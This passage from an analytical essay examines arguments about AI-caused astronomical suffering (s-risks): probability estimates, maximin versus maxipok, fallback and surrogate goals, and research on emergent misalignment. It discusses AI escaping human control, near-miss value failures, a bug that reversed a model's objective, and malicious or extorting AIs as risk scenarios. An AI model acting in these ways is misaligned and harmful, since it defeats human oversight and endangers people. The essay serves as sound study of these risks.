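The arithmetic is right if the routes are independent. With ten routes at 2% each, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. But many of the proposed routes depend on the same conditions, such as computations that can suffer. Suppose a shared condition has a 10% chance of holding, and each route has a 20% chance if it does and none otherwise. Each route still has a 2% chance, but the chance of at least one is 0.1 × (1 − 0.8^10), or about 9%. Adding more such routes cannot raise that chance above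 10%.

Althaus and Gloor raise another problem in a footnote. An indifferent AI's by-products could also be happy, and this could happen in many ways. They answer that the suffering still matters more to anyone who gives at least some priority to preventing it. This answer concerns values and doesn't change the probabilities. They also argue that because people value complicated things, fewer arrangements of matter would be valuable than would contain strong suffering. For example, many people wouldn't much care about a brain that formed by chance, felt a few seconds of bliss and vanished. This answer is better, but it also relies on giving little weight to such bliss.

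The argument therefore supports the claim that some future minds will suffer on a vast scale, but it doesn't show that suffering will outweigh happiness. Althaus and Gloor expect more happiness than suffering, and plausibly quite a bit more, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. They reject the ratio of a million to one that some prominent effective altruists suggested to them, because they think nobody knows enough about the future to be so confident. They also think the typical future may be less happy than the average across possible futures, since most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures with vast amounts of it.

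### From "comparable" to "much less likely"

Sotala and Gloor write in their abstract that s-risks are comparable to extinction in probability. In the body of the paper, they argue only that s-risks have "some reasonable probability", and they don't estimate the probability of either. Sotala told the Future of Life Institute in 2018 that some people at his and Gloor's institute thought s-risks might be even more probable than extinction, but he also called it "impossible to really give any probability estimates". If he is right, there is no basis for calling the two probabilities comparable.

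Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, a talk for the same institute, did argue that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than extinction caused by AI, because they require only technology that people worried about AI already expect. But two disasters can require the same technology and still differ greatly in probability. Suppose that AI escapes human control with a probability of 10%, that this always means extinction, and that one in five such AIs also causes astronomical suffering. The probability of astronomical suffering from escaped AI is then 2%. For the total probability of s-risks to reach 10%, about one in eleven of the futures where people keep control would also have to contain astronomical suffering.

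Later writers in the same circle have been more cautious. The Center for Reducing Suffering says only that the probability is "not negligible". DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. He argues for a low probability on the general grounds that there is no direct evidence for such events and that most intelligent agents have goals other than increasing suffering. This doesn't directly contradict the 2017 paper, because he is talking about the worst cases. If humanity fills a galaxy with minds, astronomical suffering in a tiny minority may well be as likely as extinction.

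### A thousand times worse

In a 2017 response to Daniel's talk, Christiano guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less probable than extinction, and that the available ways of reducing them were perhaps 10 times less effective. He was not responding to Sotala and Gloor's paper.

Suppose extinction has a 10% probability and a given effort would cut that by a hundredth, or 0.1 percentage points. On Christiano's figures, an s-risk has a 0.1% probability, and the same effort would cut that by a thousandth, or 0.0001 percentage points. The effort against extinction therefore removes 1,000 times as much probability, so the s-risk must be more than 1,000 times worse than extinction to take priority.

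Whether astronomical suffering can be 1,000 times worse than extinction depends almost entirely on the moral view. If the future has room for a fixed number of happy lives, extinction loses all of them. If those lives are all miserable instead, a classical utilitarian who crudely counts each happy life as +1 and each miserable one as −1 sees twice the loss, far short of 1,000 times. To pass the threshold, one miserable life would have to outweigh more than 999 happy ones. For somebody who gives future happy lives no weight, as Knutsson does, the suffering easily passes the threshold, since 10^16 victims are over a million times as many as the 8 billion people extinction would kill. Christiano's guesses could be 100 times too high or too low without changing either result.

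One participant in the debate thought an s-risk could be a million times worse than extinction. Christiano agreed that s-risks should come first if so, but warned against reaching such a figure by averaging over moral views. Suppose a hellish future is equally likely to be a million times as bad as extinction or exactly as bad. The two ratios average about 500,000. If extinction is instead measured against the hellish future, the ratios are one millionth and one, which average about a half, so the hellish future seems only twice as bad. The result depends on which outcome serves as the unit, so the average alone can't justify giving s-risks priority.

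### Maximin and maxipok

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He rejected maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. He argued that if extinction is the worst case and nobody can rule it out, maximin implies that everyone should enjoy themselves now as if extinction were imminent.

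Sotala and Gloor answer that extinction isn't the worst case, so maximin recommends avoiding the worst suffering. They think maximin might not be very different from maxipok. But if an action would make extinction certain, and extinction would rule out every hellish future, then the worst case of that action is extinction. The worst case if humanity survives is a hellish future, so maximin favours extinction, which maxipok is meant to prevent.

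If, as a defender might reply, no action could rule out hell, since aliens or a surviving AI could still create it, then every action has the same worst case, and Bostrom's complaint applies again with hell in place of extinction. Maximin also ignores probability, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of hell counts as much as an even chance. Sotala and Gloor defend maximin by saying that outcomes worse than extinction contribute significantly to the expected value of AI. That is a good reason to take those outcomes seriously, but expected value depends on probabilities, which maximin ignores.

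Sotala and Gloor don't claim to refute maxipok, because Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe can include suffering outcomes. But the rule treats all existential catastrophes as equally bad. If one plan has a 10% risk of extinction and another has a 9% risk of permanent hell, maxipok favours the second, because that plan has the higher chance of an acceptable outcome.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* makes a broader case against maxipok. In its main example, a world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but permanently reduce the future's value by 5%. If the future at full value is worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice. The rule works well only if almost all likely futures are either excellent or nearly worthless. The essay argues that this is doubtful, because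 groups with different values may divide up space and make their choices permanent.

The essay also considers whether goodness might have an upper limit, so that a happy solar system is already close to the best possible future. Badness doesn't seem to be limited in this way, since tormenting ten times as many people seems about ten times as bad. With roughly 10^22 star systems within reach, the worst future would then be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. If the chance of that worst future were more than one in 10^22, humanity's survival would be bad in expectation, and promoting extinction might be among the best things to do. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses this as an objection to defending maxipok with an upper limit on goodness, and doesn't recommend extinction. But somebody who rejects maximin and relies on expected value throughout could still favour extinction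 if they believe that goodness has a limit and badness doesn't.

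## What did the authors recommend, and how did it affect priorities?

Sotala and Gloor recommend ordinary alignment research, safeguards that would limit suffering if alignment fails, and research on suffering itself. They reason that because vast suffering goes against most people's values, an AI that shared those values would avoid causing it and try to stop others from causing it. They also favour measures against arms races, because these races make it harder to keep AI aligned. DiGiovanni adds that developers in a race have little reason to guard against rare disasters, because such precautions don't improve a system's average performance.

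The paper's own examples, such as factory farming, complicate the case for alignment. An AI that accurately learned people's current values might tolerate the suffering of any being those people overlook.

### Safeguards for when control fails

Gloor's 2016 report listed four requirements for safely reaching a good future. The right people must build the first superintelligence, know how to give it values, describe those values correctly, and get its way of making decisions right. If each had an independent 70% chance, all four would succeed only 24% of the time. Gloor wanted some researchers to work on the remaining cases, because failures can differ enormously in how much suffering they cause. He expected avoiding the worst failures to be easier than meeting all four requirements. That is plausible for foreseen disasters, but nobody can design a safeguard against a disaster they haven't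 thought of.

One such fail-safe measure is a fallback goal, a simpler and less ambitious goal that the AI switches to if its main goal fails certain safety criteria. Suppose an AI's main goal has an 80% chance of being sound, and a safety check catches 90% of flawed goals but also rejects 10% of sound ones. The chance that the AI pursues a flawed main goal falls from 20% to 2%, but the chance that it pursues a sound one also falls, from 80% to 72%. In the other 26% of cases, it uses the fallback. Somebody who mainly fears a hellish future would gladly accept this, but somebody who mainly hopes for a flourishing galaxy might not, unless the fallback gave people time to repair the main goal. Sotala and Gloor foresee this difficulty and want criteria that people with different values can agree on.

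The check could also share the goal's flaw. If the designers wrongly believe that some kind of mind can't suffer, both will probably ignore that mind's suffering. Reducing suffering isn't a safe fallback either, since it would invite extortion by rival superintelligences.

Sotala and Gloor also adopt the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion never to give an AI a complete description of human values. Yudkowsky worried that if an AI were built to maximise such a description, V, one wrong minus sign would make it maximise −V and pursue whatever people most dread. If an AI's only goal is to keep a power grid running, the same error produces blackouts, which are bad but far less so. Such an AI would also be harder to extort, because its goals give an extorter less to threaten.

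The drawback of this safeguard is that an AI without a full account of human values can't be trusted to build the best possible future. The safeguard also does nothing about suffering that arises as a by-product. The AI running the power grid has no more reason than any other indifferent AI to spare workers that suffer.

For projects that take few precautions, Gloor proposed dummy goals, which are test goals that are easy to program, interesting enough to measure progress, and fairly harmless if the AI unexpectedly becomes superintelligent while pursuing them. He also wanted safety work to concentrate on whichever way of building AI would fail worst. He suspected this was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by seeking reward, because it might produce an AI with easily satisfied goals, the kind of AI that worried him most.

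Sotala and Gloor want research on suffering, which could show which machines can suffer and whether designers can avoid that suffering. They mention the philosopher David Pearce's idea of minds motivated by "gradients of bliss". Such a robot might feel wonderful near a fire and even better away from it, so it would still move away. They also want research in economics, game theory and decision theory on how to prevent extortion.

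### Could alignment work make things worse?

One participant in the 2017 online debate about s-risks pictured the possible superintelligences as a landscape. Most of it is a flat plain of AIs that simply kill everybody. A tall, thin peak represents an AI with the right values, and a very deep pit around it represents AIs whose values are almost right. Alignment work that moves humanity from the plain towards the peak may also make a fall into the pit more likely. The participant preferred the plain if the pit was more likely than the peak.

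An indifferent AI may still create workers and simulations that suffer. As an invented example, suppose that an indifferent AI causes one unit of suffering on average and an aligned one causes none. Suppose also that alignment work lowers the chance of an indifferent AI from 90% to 70%, and raises the chance of an aligned one from 5% to 20% and of a near miss from 5% to 10%. The work then reduces expected suffering as long as a near miss causes less than four units on average.

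Gloor expected most near misses to contain no more suffering than that, and a few to be exceptionally bad. If nine in ten near misses cause one unit of suffering and the tenth causes 100, the average is 10.9, and alignment work increases expected suffering. If researchers first prevent the tenth kind, the average falls to one, and the same work reduces expected suffering. Gloor therefore advised in 2016 solving the worst failure modes first, so that further progress in alignment would be less likely to end in a terrible near miss. He added that his institute had spent too long asking whether AI safety as a whole increased or reduced suffering, when it could have looked for the parts that clearly reduced it.

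An ordinary programming mistake has reversed an AI system's goal before. DiGiovanni cites a case at OpenAI in which researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible. The case is weak evidence of how often such a mistake would survive the testing of a far more powerful system, though a superintelligence might not let anyone correct one that did.

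DiGiovanni concludes that alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI. An aligned AI might still serve a sadist, or people who don't care about digital minds. And even if developers can't otherwise control an AI, they might manage to remove a few dangerous traits, such as spite. He thinks alignment work is unlikely to be "robustly positive" for reducing s-risks, which is much more cautious than the 2017 paper's recommendation.

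### Business as usual or astronomical suffering

In a 2018 essay on priorities, Gloor cited the routes to suffering described in the 2017 paper and asked what they imply for downside-focused views. In practice, these value systems prioritize making bad outcomes less likely over making good ones more likely. He thought a view would qualify if it treated preventing extreme suffering as perhaps 100 or 1,000 times more important than creating the greatest possible happiness.

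Gloor imagined that 10% of futures are business as usual, in which life stays on Earth and continues as it does now. In another 10%, settlers fill space with minds, nearly all of which suffer, a tenth of them severely. An altruist could either turn every business-as-usual future into a paradise or make the terrible futures slightly less likely.

If business as usual contains one unit of suffering and the terrible future contains a billion, creating paradise removes 10% of one unit, or 0.1 units, in expectation. Turning one percentage point of terrible futures into business as usual removes about 10 million units. The second option is better whenever the terrible future contains more than 11 times as much suffering as business as usual.

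The example shows well why a downside-focused altruist wouldn't work on building utopia. But it assumes that terrible futures have a 10% chance of happening and that somebody knows how to reduce that chance. Gloor believed futures this bad were very rare. On the same figures, cutting their probability by one part in ten billion would do as much good as creating paradise. Nobody can tell whether an action has an effect that small, or even whether it raises or lowers the probability.

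DiGiovanni suggests looking for conditions that the world could soon enter and then never leave, such as control by an AI with fixed goals. An altruist would then only need to predict how present actions affect the next few decades, although it may still be hard to know which of these conditions lead to more suffering.

In 2018, Gloor judged that alignment work with little regard for the worst outcomes is roughly neutral or slightly positive for downside-focused views, and that work with strong concern for avoiding them is strongly positive. He favoured AIs that let people correct them, and suggested first building a limited AI that would prevent arms races without containing a full account of human values.

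### Should people who fear s-risks prevent extinction?

If humanity dies out, it can't spread suffering through space. A downside-focused view may therefore give little reason to prevent extinction, apart from the deaths themselves. Gloor made an exception for extinction caused by AI, because an AI that kills everybody would probably settle space itself.

Gloor guessed that a nuclear war or engineered pandemic would have an 80–93% chance of only delaying the settlement of space, because survivors would rebuild. He concluded that preventing all such catastrophes would make settlement 10–20% more likely. That figure is far too high unless a catastrophe is otherwise almost certain. If the chance of one is 10%, preventing it raises the chance of settlement by only 0.7 to 2 percentage points. Gloor also thought a rebuilt civilisation would more likely than not be worse than the present one, which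 is a reason to prevent the catastrophe. He still leaned towards thinking that, on a downside-focused view, the harm from making settlement more likely outweighed this benefit. The smaller figure weakens the case for that conclusion.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) argue the opposite in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They expect humanity's descendants to have roughly the values that people today would hold on reflection, and the technology to act on them. They also offer reasons meant to appeal to people who put suffering first. If humans don't settle space, someone worse might, and human settlers could relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. They add that efforts to prevent extinction also tend to improve global coordination.

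In a 2021 reply, DiGiovanni objected to weighing happiness and suffering equally. Equal weighting implies that a world of 1,000 people with perfect lives (+100 each) is worse than a world with 10,000 people in torment (−100 each) and two million people whose lives are barely worth living (+1 each), because the first world totals 100,000 and the second totals one million. Many people find this ranking hard to accept, and it matters here because a settled galaxy might contain both torment and enormous numbers of happy lives.

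DiGiovanni also doubted that moral progress would prevent new kinds of suffering. Someone who predicted in 1921 that growing compassion would outweigh any increase in the suffering people cause would have failed to foresee factory farming. In another reply, Pilz, Bergman and colleagues also argue that preventing extinction could do more harm than good in expectation.

None of this is a case for causing extinction. DiGiovanni argued strongly against it because an attempt would discredit efforts to reduce suffering, betray the trust of people with other values, and risk other global catastrophes that leave survivors.

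Wei Dai made a case for survival that doesn't depend on settling the moral question now. If a wiser civilisation concludes that its existence increases suffering, it can still decide not to spread. Gloor found this argument much weaker than it sounds, because it applies only if thoughtful people stay in control. If they do so in, say, 30% of the futures in which humanity survives, those are the futures in which s-risks were least likely anyway, and in the other 70% nobody can use the option. Gloor accepted that keeping options open has some value, since people may learn something that changes which risks matter most, but thought this value too small to make preventing extinction everybody's priority.

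### Finding work that all sides can accept

Sotala and Gloor want to avoid this conflict. They propose that everybody concentrate on work that lowers one of the two risks without raising the other, or lowers both. Gloor's 2018 verdicts show how far that is possible:

| Work | For people focused on preventing suffering | For people focused on a flourishing future |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with safeguards against the worst outcomes | Strongly positive | Positive |
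| Policies against AI arms races | Very positive | Very positive |
| Preventing nuclear war and pandemics | Unpromising, perhaps harmful | Important |
| Only making recovery from a collapse more likely | Probably harmful | Positive |

Outside AI, it is hard for a single project to lower the risk of extinction without at least slightly raising the risk of astronomical suffering, because only a surviving civilisation can settle space. But a combination of projects can lower both risks. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and 1% of surviving futures contain astronomical suffering, the total risk of such suffering is 0.9%. Raising the chance of survival to 91% increases it to 0.91%. If other work also cuts the 1% share to 0.98%, the total falls to about 0.89%, and both risks are lower than before.

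Cooperation also avoids wasted effort. DiGiovanni gives the example of one group lobbying governments against space exploration while another lobbies for it. If their efforts cancel out, both would have done better to agree on something else.

### What the paper influenced, and what merely resembles it

The clearest later use of the paper is in Gloor's 2018 essay, which cites it for the routes to suffering and for the idea that AI can be either a cause or a cure. Since Gloor wrote the essay and co-wrote the paper, the citation shows continuity in his thinking more than influence on others. Christiano and Wei Dai took part in an online debate about Daniel's talk, but that was before the paper came out, so the interest shown there did not come from the paper.

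DiGiovanni's guide discusses many of the same topics as the paper but doesn't cite it. The guide takes its definition from the 2016 article by Althaus and Gloor, and many of its mechanisms from Tomasik and Tobias Baumann, another researcher in the same circle. It also cites a 2022 profile of s-risks from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. The topic had therefore reached a wider audience by 2022, but the earlier writings and Daniel's talk could have brought that about without the paper.

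In 2023 Gloor asked alignment researchers to work on s-risks. He explained that people had entered the field because of their moral views rather than a particular talent for understanding AI systems, but the most promising measures now depended on how developers design and train those systems, which alignment researchers understand better. His suggestions included keeping AI designs well separated from harmful ones, an idea of Yudkowsky's, and preventing AIs from developing malicious traits. He conceded that it might be too early to know what the relevant systems would look like.

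The institute where the authors wrote the paper has grown but remains small. It spent $28,422 in 2014, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page, and in late 2025 it was trying to raise $400,000 towards its budget for the next year. Its focus on conflict between AIs matches the paper's call for research on extortion. But the institute's researchers were already discussing extortion and cooperation before 2017, so the agenda and the paper probably have a common source.

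### What the Center works on now

The Center on Long-Term Risk currently focuses on harmful tendencies in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them, according to its *About us* page. Its *Summer Update 2026* divides the research into an experimental programme on the "personas" of language models and a theoretical one on safe Pareto improvements.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes how its researchers helped discover emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious much more generally. A malicious AI is especially worrying for s-risks because it might create suffering on purpose. The Center also led work on inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks. Anthropic found that the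 technique can prevent emergent misalignment, and OpenAI has also followed up on the original discovery.

This research has reached the leading AI companies, while the argument about astronomical suffering hasn't visibly done so. It also complicates the older proposals. Gloor's dummy goals would require researchers to choose a goal and program it in, but emergent misalignment shows that training a model to do one thing can change its behaviour in areas the training didn't cover.

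A safe Pareto improvement changes how AIs bargain so that every party does at least as well as it would have otherwise. Baumann proposed one version, called a surrogate goal. An AI that cares about people could be modified to care just as much about preventing some meaningless pattern in a computer's memory. An extorter could then threaten to create the pattern instead of threatening to torture people, and if it carried out the threat, nobody would suffer. This would address the risk of coercion described in the paper only if the extorter believes that the AI really cares about the pattern and the AI doesn't become easier to extort.

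The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun drafting policies on such bargaining to propose to AI companies. It warns that some attempts to promote safe Pareto improvements could undermine them. Its researchers are still working out when either programme might make s-risks worse.
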